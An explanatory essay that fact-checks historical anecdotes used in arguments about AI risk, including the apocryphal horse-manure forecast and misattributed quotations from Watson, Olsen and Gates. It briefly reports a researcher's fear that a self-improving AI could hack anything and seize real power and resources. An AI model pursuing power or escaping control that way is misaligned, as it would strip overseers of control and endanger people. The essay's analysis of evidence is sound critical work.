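# Fact-checking the historical stories used in arguments about AI risk

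## How historical stories are used in arguments about AI risk

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes severe harm, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. In May 2023, leading figures in the field signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That year, The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* set AI alongside older existential risks (threats to humanity as a species), such as nuclear war, plagues and asteroid strikes. It opened with a story from 1945, in which the physicist Enrico Fermi offered a bet on whether the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

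Writers on AI risk turn to historical cases because nobody has seen machines more capable than humans slip permanently out of control, so there is no record of how often that ends badly. They cite the Luddites, the cities supposedly about to be buried in horse manure, Ernest Rutherford calling atomic power "moonshine", and the experts who saw no future for aeroplanes. Whether such a story happened as people tell it is a separate question from whether it supports the conclusion they draw from it, though the two are easily confused.

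*Six Gutenberg Revolutions in a Row* (Liu, Palmer and Erkers, 2026) discusses a wider reason people turn to historical stories. Beatrice Erkers of the Foresight Institute remarks that Silicon Valley has taken to historical analogies, especially the Renaissance and the age of empires. The historian Ada Palmer replies that people in a crisis look to other periods, real or imagined. During and after the French Revolution, for example, they dressed in what they took to be the clothes of ancient Rome. Palmer calls history "a wide palette of alternatives", but people choose which examples to take from it, which is a problem for anyone who wants evidence. When they remember and quote only the striking cases, the sample is biased towards whatever made those cases striking, which statisticians call a selection effect.

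### Three ways of arguing from the past

The *false-alarm argument* is that because past warnings about technology proved wrong, warnings about AI are probably wrong too. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave an influential version of it in a 2023 essay for his firm, a16z. Andreessen wrote that every new technology that mattered set off a "moral panic", and he credited Pessimists Archive, a project that collects old scares, with documenting the pattern. The economist Jeffrey Miron, in *Will AI Destroy the World?*, finds the same pattern. Miron grants that this time could be different, "but we would bet against it."

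Some writers argue that warnings about AI are probably wrong because they belong to the same class as earlier predictions of technological catastrophe, which did not come true. The argument depends mostly on the claim about the class, which few writers defend. Reason's *DONT PAUSE AI RESEARCH* (2023) cites forecasts that 75 per cent of animal species would die out before 2000 and that oil production would peak around 2022, and concludes that AI fears deserve "a grain of salt". Neither forecast is about a new technology. The class has become something like "alarming things that credentialed people once predicted", which also includes alarming predictions that came true.

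The *failed-denial argument* holds that because experts who called a technology impossible or distant proved wrong, experts who say this of dangerous AI may be wrong too. Ruben's newsletter post *why ai will fail* uses such mistakes to argue against people who expect AI to flop. Steve Ballmer of Microsoft gave the iPhone no chance of a significant market share, and the economist Paul Krugman compared the internet's economic impact to the fax machine's. The post is about whether AI will succeed. To argue that AI is dangerous, a writer must also claim that a sufficiently successful AI would be hard to control, and Ballmer's opinion of the iPhone has no bearing on that. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 essay on the missing "fire alarm" for AI is the best-known use of the argument by someone who fears the technology. Even if everything in the essay is right, it shows only that expert denial is weak reassurance,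 not that dangerous AI is coming.

Miron and Ruben use some of the same stories. Miron's list includes Ballmer, Krugman and the astronomer Clifford Stoll, who dismissed the internet as "baloney" in 1995. Miron concludes from these stories that "catastrophic predictions about new technologies overestimate harms". But all three men wrongly predicted that a new technology would have little effect, and none predicted a catastrophe. If their mistakes teach anything about AI, it is that clever people underrate new technology, which is Ruben's point and counts against Miron's. The only item in the passage that fits Miron's conclusion is the automation panic of the 1960s, when people feared mass unemployment.

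The *precedent argument* uses a past case as a guide to how people should act, or what they should expect, when a powerful technology arrives. The Washington Times (2026) used the example of the horse and the car in a May commentary on AI and data centres. Keeping a horse had been a privilege of people with means, and the car extended that privilege to others. The commentary accepts that AI will bring disparities in wealth, but says progress always has. Ibrahim, an executive at Google DeepMind, drew a warning from earlier technology investing in an interview with Fortune (2026), saying that the people involved did not discuss the risks as they should have and that people investing in AI should. Both arguments depend on AI resembling the past case in the respect that matters. The resemblance to cars is fairly easy to believe for unequal access but much harder to believe for loss of control,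 because cars do not act on plans of their own.

### The autumn of 2026

These arguments were especially frequent in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a 28-year-old researcher, had resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned publicly of "a strong chance that we could all die in the immediate future", as the Georgia Public Policy Foundation's *Who's Afraid of AI?* (2026) quotes him. He worries that developers are racing towards a self-improving system that could hack anything and acquire real power and resources. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (making AI systems pursue what their makers intend) at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI kills all humans within about ten years at 10 per cent. Others gave figures of up to 30 per cent.

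Replies came within days, and many of them drew on history. George Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, called the technology timeline "littered with apocalyptic warnings" and attributed the new ones partly to "Luddism". A day later the Irish site TechCentral ran *Don't panic! It's always been like this!* (2026), a column by Marie Boran. She cites 1940s newspapers that called the computer a "controlled monster", as well as fears about the "grey goo" of runaway nanomachines, "frankenfood", and the "bicycle face" that Victorians thought women cyclists would develop. She predicts that in thirty years someone will write a column about the Great AI Panic of the 2020s. Unlike many writers who make this argument, Boran concedes that the loudest alarms now come from the people building AI, which she calls "a genuinely new development".

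Arguments from precedent appeared at the same time. Fadah Jassem (2026), in *Why the hubbub about AI is nothing new*, observed that game-changing technologies have always vexed politicians and regulators. For American public radio, Hale and Raney (2026), in *AI has sparked anxiety*, turned to the writer Michael Sacacas for what earlier generations can teach about managing such fears. In November the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published Rikki Schlott (2026), *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, whose full title adds that history shows technology making lives better rather than worse. That may well be true on average, but an average over many technologies is a poor guide to the worst outcome of one of them, which is what Coxon and Hubinger were talking about.

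Deutsche Bank made the most substantial contributions. In September Adrian Cox, a thematic strategist at its research arm, published a report on the poor record of technology predictions, built on selected quotations. A poor record of prediction counts equally against those who foresee doom and those who foresee nothing much. Cox's earlier work includes points for both sides. 张 (Zhang), in *人工智能70年* ("Seventy Years of AI"), summarises an August report in which Cox drew fourteen lessons from the field's history since 1956. One is that intuition badly underestimates exponential growth, such as that of the computing power used to train major systems, which grew about 1.4-fold a year before the deep-learning era and about fourfold a year in it. Another is that market valuations were close to historic highs.

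The bank also takes the possibility of very powerful AI seriously. *生存还是毁灭？* ("Survival or Destruction?"), by 张 (Zhang), describes a later 20-page report that works through a scenario in which superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, arrives around 2030. The report argues that every firm will have to adopt AI or retreat to a smaller business, just as every industry eventually had to connect to electricity. According to *AI股大幅回撤逼近？* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial site 中金在线, a study the bank released on 1 December examined 19 technologies over more than 200 years, from railways to semiconductors, and found several warning signs in the AI industry. Those warnings are for investors, so quoting the study in an argument about extinction confuses financial risk with the risk of extinction.

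Some of that autumn's sceptics questioned the motives behind warnings about AI instead of drawing on history. Michael Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argued that extinction warnings also advertise the technology's extraordinary power. *Prazne obljube pogube* ("Empty Promises of Doom", 2026), in the Slovenian weekly Mladina, combined the two approaches. It complained of recycled clichés and doubted that technology magnates who want to slow development act from altruism. Ioan Marc Jones (2026) did much the same in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for Pull the Plug, a campaign hostile to the AI industry, so the industry's opponents use the false-alarm argument too.

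Most of the dated predictions Jones cites as evidence are promises. Bill Gates said in 2004 that spam would be gone in two years. Elon Musk said some fifteen years ago that a man would walk on Mars within ten years. These are good reasons to distrust technology leaders as forecasters, and that distrust should extend to their assurances that they can keep AI under control. Jones also writes that none of the earlier warnings has come to pass, but the period covered by Hubinger's warning has about ten years left.

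### How to check a story

Checking starts with the earliest appearance of a story. Krugman's line about the fax machine, which both Miron and Ruben rely on, comes from an article in the magazine *Red Herring* of 10 June 1998, as the fact-checking site Snopes confirms. When *Business Insider* asked Krugman about it in 2013, he misremembered it as part of a playful piece for an anniversary issue of *The New York Times Magazine*. Because even honest, detailed recollections can be wrong, checkers separate them from records made at the time. A *contemporary record* is a document made at the time of the event, such as a newspaper report, letter, minute or law. A *later recollection* is an account given years afterwards by someone who took part in the event or heard of it.

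The next step is to read the original. Econlib (2018) quotes Krugman as predicting that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet's impact on the economy had been "no greater than the fax machine's". He was predicting economic impact by a certain date, so a retelling in which he calls the internet no more useful than a fax machine would change the claim and make it sillier. Retellers often call him a Nobel laureate, but he won the prize in 2008, ten years after the prediction. They also get details wrong. Miron, for example, says Ballmer discussed the iPhone with *Fortune*, but the interview appeared in *USA Today*.

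Context can reverse the meaning of a story. Boran quotes Alan Turing's remark that "we should have to expect the machines to take control", and adds that Turing then laughed it off by comparing the fear of thinking machines to a fear of being outcompeted by a pig or a rat. The pig and the rat appear in Turing's 1951 BBC talk *Can Digital Computers Think?*. There he says that people do not worry about pigs overtaking them because it would take millions of years, but that the new danger is "much closer". He guesses that it will come within a millennium if it comes at all, and calls it something that can give us anxiety. Boran's "We're still here" therefore does not refute him.

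Some remarks have no contemporary record. Workweek (2022) includes in its list of bad predictions a bank president's advice to Henry Ford's lawyer, Horace Rackham, not to invest in Ford because horses were here to stay. Newspapers don't report private advice to one investor, so the surviving source is someone's account of the conversation, told after Ford's fame had made the story worth telling.

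Shared mistakes can help show who copied whom. Robert Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, wrote in *InfoWorld* in 1995 that the internet would "catastrophically collapse" in 1996, and later put the column in a blender and ate it before an audience. *Scientific American* says he ate it in 1999, at the Sixth International World Wide Web Conference. Workweek also gives 1999, but the conference met in April 1997. Two writers are unlikely to have made that mistake independently, so either one list copied the other or both drew on a common source, and together they count as one source for the date. EM360Tech reproduces a longer passage of the column and summarises Metcalfe's reasons, which included overload and poor security. His prediction was both a denial that the internet would succeed and a warning of disaster, so writers can use it as an example of either.

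### Three verdicts, and what they leave open

A story is *accurate* when documents show that the event or remark happened and the usual retelling keeps its meaning, as with Krugman's fax machine. It is *distorted* when it has a real basis but the retelling changes the words, context, date or meaning, as with Turing's pig. It is *apocryphal* when nobody has found a source from the time and the story first appears much later. A verdict of apocryphal is always provisional because someone may still find a source from the time.

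Accurate stories can still be used to support a bad argument. Miron's list attaches true stories to a conclusion they do not fit. A subtler problem applies even to a perfect list. If Andreessen is right that every important technology drew warnings of catastrophe, a warning does not help distinguish dangerous technologies from harmless ones. The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. If, purely for illustration, five of a hundred such technologies were catastrophic and people warned about all hundred, a warning would be equally probable for a dangerous technology and a harmless one. The ratio would be 1, and hearing a warning should leave a listener's estimate of the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent. If people had warned about all five dangerous technologies but only half of the harmless ones, the ratio would be 2, and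 a warning would raise the chance to about 9.5 per cent.

If Andreessen's premise is right, warnings are uninformative, so they give no reason to think the danger is smaller than it looked before anyone warned of it. Most warnings in the example are wrong, but only because the example assumes that catastrophes are rare, and a collection of unfounded panics cannot show how rare they really are. "Probably wrong" is also compatible with what Hubinger said, since someone who gives extinction a 10 per cent chance expects it not to happen.

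The dispute over motive can be analysed in the same way. If companies would issue extinction warnings whether or not they saw danger, because the warnings are good for business, then the likelihood ratio for those warnings falls towards 1, as Serazio's argument implies. This explanation is more plausible for a chief executive than for Coxon, who left the company.

A false story can still illustrate a sound point. Jones's title borrows from Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf, in which the wolf does eventually come. The fable's lesson that false alarms use up trust holds even if there was no boy. Ibrahim similarly recommended apocalyptic Hollywood films as cautionary tales. How much a false story weakens an argument depends on how it is used. If nobody ever made the manure forecast, someone who mentions it to illustrate that trends can break loses only the illustration, but someone who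 counts it among the experts' failed predictions loses a piece of evidence.

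## The horse manure forecast that nobody has found

In the usual story, The Times of London warned in 1894 that within fifty years every street in the city would lie under nine feet of horse manure. Four years later, the world's first international planning conference met in New York to tackle the problem, but it broke up after three days instead of ten because no delegate could see a solution. Then the motor car replaced the horse and the problem disappeared. People who tell the story usually want to show that forecasts of disaster leave out human ingenuity.

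Nobody has found the forecast or the conference described in the story. Horse manure was a real problem, but it went away for more complicated reasons than those given in the story.

### Where the story came from

The earliest version that anyone has traced is *The Great Horse-Manure Crisis of 1894* (2004), by the historian Stephen Davies for the Foundation for Economic Education, an American libertarian think tank. Davies attributed the nine feet to "one writer" in The Times, without a name, day or page, and gave no source for the conference. He did cite scholarly works on horses and their dung, and the solid figures around the two unsourced anecdotes make them look better supported than they are.

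Davies was arguing against planning. He concluded that people with the right economic institutions usually solve their problems, and that governments should reject the "precautionary principle", which bars any technology until it is proved harmless. The modern alarm he had in mind was about the price of oil.

The retellings soon differed. Sawyer (2005), in *The Great Horse Manure Crisis of 1894*, credited Davies but moved the conference to 1894. Eric Morris (2007), in *From Horse Power to Horsepower*, made The Times the forecaster and changed the date to 1950. He added that a "New York prognosticator of the 1890s" expected manure to reach Manhattan's third-storey windows by 1930. Nobody has identified this prognosticator. Morris ended with a list of further reading but did not say which item, if any, either forecast came from. The bestseller *SuperFreakonomics* repeated his version in 2009.

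Later versions changed more details. A commentary from the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, puts the forecast in quotation marks as the newspaper's own words. University of Bath's blog post *Horse manure will bury London 9 feet deep by 1950* turns it into a headline. Mental Floss' *The Surprising Source of New York's First Environmental Problem* changes the third-storey windows to "30-story buildings". The last two both give the date as 1950, although fifty years from 1894 is 1944, which suggests that both descend from Morris. Well over a hundred thousand web pages now repeat the story, and every version with a traceable source leads back to Davies, who wrote 110 years after the supposed forecast.

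### The search for a source

Ugo Bardi of the University of Florence searched for the Times article and reported in *Climate Change and the Horse Manure Catastrophe* (Cassandra's Legacy, 2016) that it did not seem to exist. In January 2018, Rose Wild wrote in The Times that the paper had never printed the forecast (Bardi, *The Impossible Battle against Fake News*, 2018). An article in The Times of 8 June 1894 does complain about dust and mud, but it contains no forecast. Lee Jackson writes in *Dirty Old London* that London's "mud" was largely horse dung, so the article's writer was probably complaining about manure.

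The design podcast 99% Invisible also told the story, in *The Big Crapple*. Its editors have since added a note calling some details of the "crisis" and the conference unsubstantiated, but the text still uses "the NYC conference" to date the founding of Harvard's landscape school.

The most useful evidence is on *Talk:Great horse manure crisis of 1894*, where Wikipedia's editors discuss their article on the subject. In March 2019 one editor reported searching the New York Times archive and finding no manure crisis in 1894 and no major international conference in New York in 1898. That June a user writing as Davies explained that he had taken both claims from an American website that has since vanished. "To my shame I didn't actually check this," he wrote. He disowned the two references but stood by his general argument. He also remembered that the site was quite detailed about the conference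 and included quotations, but he had ignored these because he only wanted an illustration.

If that memory is right, a version older than 2004 existed. But it is a recollection, fifteen years later, of a page that nobody can now recover. Even the page would have been about a century too late to be a contemporary record.

A similar story is certainly older. In his January 2003 lecture *Aliens Cause Global Warming*, the novelist Michael Crichton (2003) asked his audience to imagine what New Yorkers in 1900 would have worried about on behalf of people in 2000. "Probably", he said, they would have wondered where to get enough horses and what to do about the dung. Crichton offered this as a guess and did not attribute it to anyone. There is no sign that Davies or his vanished website copied him, but a thought experiment like this could easily turn into a quotation after a few retellings.

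The conference is harder to rule out, because city reformers met often in those years. Davies guessed that the website had garbled one of the early Municipal League conferences, most likely one in Indianapolis. The Attic of Gallimaufry's *Crisis of 1894* (2020), a debunking page otherwise scathing about the story, accepts that a planning meeting at about that time "apparently did occur", but it names no account of one, and nobody has produced any minutes. The first planning conferences with known proceedings took place in Washington in May 1909 and in London in October 1910. Neither set of proceedings mentions a meeting in 1898 or includes a session on manure. So some meeting in 1898 is quite possible, but there is no evidence of one where the attendees gave up in despair over horses.

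On present evidence, the nine-foot forecast, the despairing conference and the prediction that manure would reach third-storey windows are all apocryphal. Davies suspects that the reference to The Times has the wrong date and that the real concern came a few years earlier, so the late 1880s might be worth searching.

### What people wrote about manure at the time

Londoners did write about manure, and the best source is W. J. Gordon's 1893 book *The Horse World of London*. In January 1894, a reviewer in The Spectator called it "exhaustive" and full of facts. Gordon wrote in the chapter "The Jobmaster's Horse" that London's wheeled traffic needed more than 300,000 horses. He also cited an 1891 count of 92,372 vehicles entering the City of London, the square mile at the centre, in twenty-four hours.

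For a long time the dung was worth money. *The 'Charmed Circle'*, a study of the farmland around London, includes a 1748 account by the Swedish traveller Pehr Kalm, who credited the city's manure for the rich growth of the hay meadows. London's livestock ate the hay, and their dung went back to the fields. In the mid-nineteenth century, Henry Mayhew described in *London Labour and the London Poor, volume 2* how dealers sold street manure to farmers by the barge-load.

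By the 1890s the manure trade was failing. In *The Cab Horse*, Gordon wrote, "All over London horse owners are growling about this manure question." Manure had once brought in threepence per horse per week, but now an owner was lucky to get a farthing, a twelfth as much. Many gave it away, and others paid to have it removed as trade refuse. Gordon had already made the complaint in a magazine article, which a newspaper reprinted in February 1892 as *The Cab Horses of London*. American cities went through the same change. Morris describes stable owners paying for removal by the end of the century, and heaps forty and even sixty feet high on vacant lots in New York.

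Gordon treated all this as a nuisance and an expense. When he looked ahead in the book, he predicted that breeders would adapt horses better to their work. Londoners complained in 1893, but he recorded no panic.

The sharpest surviving alarm is a 1908 American article by Harold Bolce, "The Horse Vs. Health", which the historian Joel Tarr describes in American Heritage's *Urban Pollution*. Bolce blamed 20,000 deaths a year in New York on "maladies that fly in the dust", most of which he put down to horse manure. He estimated the total cost of horses at about a hundred million dollars a year, including the value of the lives lost and the costs of hospitals, street cleaning and traffic jams. That figure is far-fetched, but the basic worry was sound, since flies that bred in manure did carry typhoid and infant diarrhoea. Bolce, the best-documented alarmist about horses, was campaigning for motor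 vehicles, whereas the pessimists in the usual story fail to see them coming.

### How deep would it have been?

Even if nobody made the forecast, anyone can check the arithmetic. In 1900, health officials in Rochester, New York, calculated that the city's 15,000 horses produced enough manure in a year to cover one acre to a depth of 175 feet. London had about twenty times as many horses. At the same rate, they would produce enough to cover 3,500 acres one foot deep in a year, and 175,000 acres in fifty years.

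The street area has to be an assumption. Two thousand miles of street, forty feet wide, cover a little under 10,000 acres, a reasonable round figure for London at the time. Dividing 175,000 by 10,000 gives a depth of 17.5 feet, nearly twice the figure in the story.

That is probably too deep, because the Rochester pile must have been very loose. Sanitary experts put a city horse's output at 15 to 30 pounds a day, with an average of about 22. At that average, the Rochester figure implies that the manure weighed about 16 pounds per cubic foot, a quarter as much as water. Fresh dung without straw is nearly as heavy as water, and manure at that density would lie only 4.4 feet deep.

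Much of the dung also fell in stables and never reached the streets. *The Big Stink* (Braverman, 2015) quotes a radio interview in which Jackson put London's output in the 1890s at 1,000 tons a day. At 22 pounds each a day, 300,000 horses would produce about 2,900 tons. The smaller figure may cover only the dung that landed on the road, or Jackson may have used a lower weight per horse.

| Daily dung | Packing | Depth after 50 years |
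|---|---|---|
| 2,900 tons (300,000 horses at 22 lb) | loose, as in Rochester | 17.5 ft |
| 2,900 tons | as dense as water | 4.4 ft |
| 1,000 tons (Jackson) | loose, as in Rochester | 5.9 ft |
| 1,000 tons | as dense as water | 1.5 ft |

Nine feet is within this range, so whoever came up with the figure may have done a similar calculation, and its plausible size has probably helped the story survive. But the calculation assumes that for fifty years nobody removes any manure and none of it rots or washes away. It also assumes a constant number of horses, and growth would raise the figure. Londoners in 1894 had no reason to expect the streets to go uncleaned, because boys of twelve to fourteen dodged through the traffic to scoop up the dung as it fell.

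### What cleared the streets

The end of the story, in which cars solve the whole problem, has a real basis but is distorted. Street cleaning and electric trams had begun to reduce the manure before cars were common.

The engineer George Waring took over New York's street cleaning in 1895. His crews collected manure and dead horses and sold what they could for fertiliser and glue, and he pushed for laws that made owners stable their horses overnight instead of leaving them in the street. Morris, who favours the car, says these reforms had a "tremendous effect" and that cities across the country copied them. Ed Jefferson (2024), in *Horse Manure Fake News*, goes further, claiming that cities typically solved the problem with regulation and paid street cleaners long before motor vehicles were everywhere. That is too strong for New York. Cleaners could keep the streets passable, but the horses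 went on producing manure, and Bolce and others were still protesting about 120,000 horses in 1908.

Electricity began to reduce the number of horses before petrol did. Cable cars and electric trolleys spread through American cities from the late 1880s. In 1890 about 22,000 horses and mules still pulled many of the streetcars in New York and Brooklyn, but electric streetcars replaced the last of New York's horse-drawn ones in 1917 (Roka 2024, *Mass Transit and Manure*). Private cars came later. Americans bought 4,192 of them in 1900 and 356,000 in 1912, when traffic counts in New York first showed more cars than horses. Lorries did not replace horses for freight until the 1920s.

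Some people at the time also saw the change coming. In 1892 Carroll Wright, the United States Commissioner of Labor, wrote that electric power was cheaper than horses and better for a city's health and safety. In January 1896 the Milan newspaper *Corriere della Sera* predicted that motor cars would rid the streets of manure. Others had doubts, including a writer in *Lippincott's Magazine* who thought Americans were too fond of horses to take up motor vehicles widely. But the claim that nobody in the 1890s could imagine a way out is wrong, and the story depends on that claim as much as on the forecast of nine feet of manure.

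### The story in arguments about AI

The manure forecast appears much less often in arguments about AI risk than in arguments about climate change or oil. Writers who call AI risk a false alarm mostly use other examples. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites the population bomb and peak oil. It also counts as a failed prediction a pundit's 2019 warning that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions. This is an odd example of a false alarm, because Covid-19 arrived within months and killed seven million people by CSIS's own figure. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) puts AI at the end of a series that includes nuclear war, overpopulation and global warming, and says that demand for "techno-apocalypses" far exceeds supply. It concedes that each prediction should be judged on its own reasoning.

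The nearest recent use comes from the conservative site PJ Media, which in May 2026 told the manure story at length and admitted that the nine feet and the conference appear to be "later embellishments or urban legends". It still drew the lesson that free people find a way out of seemingly inevitable disasters, and applied it to climate change. It mentioned AI only as good news, because data centres need so much electricity that technology companies are paying for new nuclear reactors.

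PJ Media deserves credit for the admission. Even without The Times, it is still true that horse pollution was a serious and worsening problem and that new machines largely ended it. But the story no longer has a failed forecaster, and Davies needed one because he told it to discredit people who extend today's trend into the future. He replied in 2019 that the general argument is still correct, which is fair as far as the number of horses goes, but he did not name anyone who had made such a forecast and been wrong.

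If someone did find a signed article containing the nine-foot prediction, it would be a real case of a confident forecast that a new technology overturned. But the harm in that forecast came from the old technology, the horse, and the car removed it, whereas people who worry about AI expect the new technology to cause the harm. A closer parallel is 1890s predictions about the car's own effects, and the optimists did badly at those. *Scientific American* promised a vehicle that was "always noiseless or nearly so". Tarr, writing around the 1970s, called the motor vehicle's proponents "extremely shortsighted" for believing that it would create no new health problems. Morris argues that the car probably does less damage per mile than the horse did, and notes that horses and their vehicles killed New Yorkers at a higher rate in 1900 than cars did in 2003. He may well be right, but he accepts that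 cars may do more harm in total because there are so many more of them.

A defender of the story could answer that the exact technologies don't matter, and that the lesson is about people adapting. In Davies's account, as horses became more expensive to feed and house, their owners had more reason to look for something else, and inventors had more reason to supply it. Gordon's cab owners, who paid to have their dung heaps carted away, fit this very well. But the mechanism works only if the harm builds up slowly and visibly, costs money to people who can do something about it, and leaves them able to recover from mistakes along the way. If AI goes wrong through a long run of visible and expensive accidents, Davies's mechanism might work again. Coxon and Hubinger, however, warned in September 2026 about an outcome that nobody survives to learn from, and rising prices would do little to prevent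 that. The disagreement is therefore about how suddenly AI could go wrong, and the horse manure story has no bearing on that question.

The story illustrates that trends break, which applies to AI forecasts too. Someone who predicts superintelligence by a given year by extending the growth of computing power in a straight line is making the kind of forecast that Davies mocked. The story is a reason to be less confident in the date, but a much weaker reason to think that such a system would be safe whenever it came.

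Another Hoover Institution paper uses the rise and collapse of horse populations as a warning about what AI could do to people. For most of the nineteenth century, new technology made horses more useful. Railways, for example, needed them to collect and deliver freight at both ends of the line. Then engines took over that work too, and the number of horses fell. The paper treats the collapse as a "proof of concept" for people benefiting from AI at first and later becoming obsolete. In this version the new technology is the source of the danger, as it is in arguments about AI risk, and the story doesn't depend on anything The Times may have printed. One weakness is that people have some say in what AI their companies and governments build, whereas horses had no say in whether anyone built cars.

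## Famous quotations about computers that surfaced decades later

Unlike the horse manure forecast, the best-known wrong predictions about computers are attributed to a named person, with a job title and a year. In 1943 Thomas Watson, chairman of IBM, supposedly said there was a world market for "maybe five computers". In 1977 Ken Olsen, president of the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), supposedly said there was no reason for anyone to have a computer at home. In 1981 Bill Gates supposedly said that 640 kilobytes of memory ought to be enough for anybody. All three quotations suit the failed-denial argument because each man ran a company in the computer industry.

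According to Ed Bott's blog, Kevin Maney, a journalist and biographer of Watson, checked about half a dozen such lines for USA Today and found that only one was real. Fred Shapiro, editor of *The Yale Book of Quotations*, and Garson O'Toole, who runs the website Quote Investigator, did most of the other research.

### Watson's five computers

Maney searched Watson's speeches and documents, and articles of the time about IBM, and did not find the line. The earliest English version Shapiro reports in *Did I.B.M. Really See a World Market "For About Five Computers"?* is from the 1981 book *Facts and Fallacies*, 38 years after the supposed remark and 25 years after Watson's death. An older German version was published in *Der Spiegel* in May 1965. It said that when the first commercial computers came out in the early 1950s, Watson estimated that the American economy would need five at most. This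 version, the oldest known, gives a different decade and market, and it too appeared more than ten years after the event.

IBM brought out its first commercial scientific computer, the 701, in the early 1950s. Watson told stockholders about it on 29 April 1952, in a speech that *The IBM 701 and Software-as-a-Service* (2011) quotes. On 28 April 1953 his son, Thomas Watson Jr., told them how it had sold. IBM had taken a "paper plan" for the machine to some 20 firms, expecting five orders, and "we came home with orders for 18". IBM's archivists believe that the famous line is a misunderstanding of this remark, according to their reply in Playing in the World Game's *Bad Business Decisions*. If they are right, the son's remark about unexpectedly high demand was turned into a mistaken prediction by his father.

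This is the most likely origin, since the company, the surname and the number all match. But other people also said that a few computers would be enough. In 1946 Charles Galton Darwin, the naturalist's grandson and head of Britain's National Physical Laboratory, wrote that "one machine would suffice to solve all the problems" the whole country might bring to it. Sciencebase's *Predictive text* (2015) presents his remark alongside the Watson legend. In a 1969 lecture that Landau (2008) found and posted in *Three digital computers*, Lord Bowden, who joined the computer maker Ferranti in 1950, recalled the mathematician Douglas Hartree telling him that three machines then under construction would do all the calculations Britain would ever need. In 1985 Eric Weiss, an editor at a computing history journal, was still asking readers who had said that only a few computers were needed. People may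 have attributed the story to others before they attributed it to Watson, the most famous name in the business.

The date given for the remark also varied. In 1985 a San Diego newspaper columnist dated it to 1958, two years after the elder Watson died, and in 1986 a signature on the Usenet discussion network dated it to 1943. *Thomas J. Watson, Sr*, a short biography from the IEEE Computer Society, describes the 1943 remark as "probably apocryphal", and nobody has found evidence that he made it.

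### Olsen and the computer in the home

In the usual version, Olsen told the World Future Society in Boston in 1977 that there was "no reason for any individual to have a computer in his home", and *Time* magazine reported it. Shapiro could find no such report in *Time*, or any other record from around 1977. O'Toole (2016), in *Kenneth Olsen Computer Quote*, traced the line's popularity to *The Experts Speak*, a 1984 collection of mistaken predictions by Christopher Cerf and Victor Navasky. The book's footnote cites a 1982 interview with David Ahl. O'Toole (2017), under the same title, announced further finds, including some in *Creative Computing*, the magazine Ahl founded.

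Ahl had worked at DEC and wanted the company to sell a personal computer. *Popular Computing* printed his account of the meeting where he presented the plan to Olsen and other executives. In Ahl's telling, after some tension, Olsen said he saw no reason anyone would want a computer in the home, which effectively ended the plan. Olsen could have said the same thing at both a committee meeting and a convention, but the evidence for both comes from Ahl, who had lost a project because of Olsen's opinion.

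In January 2000, Olsen told the management scholar Edgar Schein that the quotation was ridiculous, since he had computers at home and his wife played Scrabble on them. By his account, he had said long before that someone who raids the refrigerator at night does not want to report it to a computer that plans the meals. Snopes concludes from this that Olsen was rejecting a central computer that would run the whole house and did not object to personal computers.

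That explanation would suit an audience of futurists, but it is a later recollection by Olsen, whose reputation had suffered from the line. Some of his remarks from the early 1980s also count against it. A trade magazine in 1982 quoted him as saying that home computers were "in closets unused". In 1983 *Business Week* quoted him as predicting that the personal computer would "fall flat on its face in business" because users wanted to share files. O'Toole had seen only an online extract of the *Business Week* quotation and warned that it still needed checking on paper. The Centre for Computing History's *There is no reason anyone would want a computer in their home* gives another explanation, that Olsen wanted his staff to concentrate on large machines.

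The best verdict is "distorted", with some doubt. Olsen admitted saying something about computers in the home, but nobody has confirmed the famous words or the occasion, and his account and Ahl's differ on what kind of computer he meant. TechRadar's *There is no reason for any individual to have a computer* still presents the line as a quote of the day, but places it under the future of smart homes, which is closer to Olsen's account than most retellings are.

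### Gates and 640K

IBM's first personal computer, which ran Microsoft's operating system, limited ordinary program memory to 640 kilobytes. According to the legend recounted in Channel Daily News, Bill Gates defended the limit at a trade show in 1981. In a Scientific American column, David Pogue called the remark perhaps the most quoted bad technology prediction of all and said Gates never made it.

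The 640K remark attributed to Gates changed in under five years from an admission about an old assumption to a boast with a specific date. Shapiro (2010), in *640K ought to be enough for anyone*, found an *InfoWorld* editorial from April 1985 that quoted Gates, without a source, as saying that when Microsoft set the limit "we thought nobody would ever need that much memory". In November 1988 a writer in the same magazine claimed that Gates had "once" said 640K was more than anyone needed. On 1 January 1990 the magazine's timeline of the 1980s put "640K ought to be enough for anyone" in quotation marks next to the launch of the IBM PC.

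Gates has repeatedly denied saying that 640K of memory ought to be enough for anybody. According to StorageNewsletter's *640K Ought to Be Enough fo Anybody*, he told Bloomberg in 1996 that he had said "some stupid things and some wrong things, but not this". He added that nobody in computing would call any amount of memory enough for all time, because the need for it roughly doubled every couple of years. In *Does “640K” Really Belong to Bill Gates?*, Shapiro reproduced a comment signed "billg" that makes the same point, and asked whether it was authentic.

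In a 1989 recording, Gates said that when the 640K limit was chosen in 1981, he had felt he was "providing enough freedom for 10 years". The question-and-answer page *did bill gates say 640k ought to be enough for everyone* quotes this passage alongside the 1985 editorial. By his own rule of thumb of one doubling every two years, the limit would have lasted less than seven years, because it was ten times the 64 kilobytes that earlier machines could handle, or a little over three doublings. Someone commenting on Imran On Tech (2007) took the recording as proof that Gates's denial of the quotation was false. That goes too far, since expecting a limit to last ten years is different from expecting it to last forever. The quotation is distorted, because Gates did overestimate how long 640K would be enough, but nobody has found him saying that it always would be.

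### The forecast that really appeared in print

*Popular Mechanics* is supposed to have predicted in 1949 that "computers in the future may weigh no more than 1.5 tons". This quotation has a contemporary record in that year's March issue, where the article *Brains That Click* described machines that filled whole rooms and weighed as much as 100 tons.

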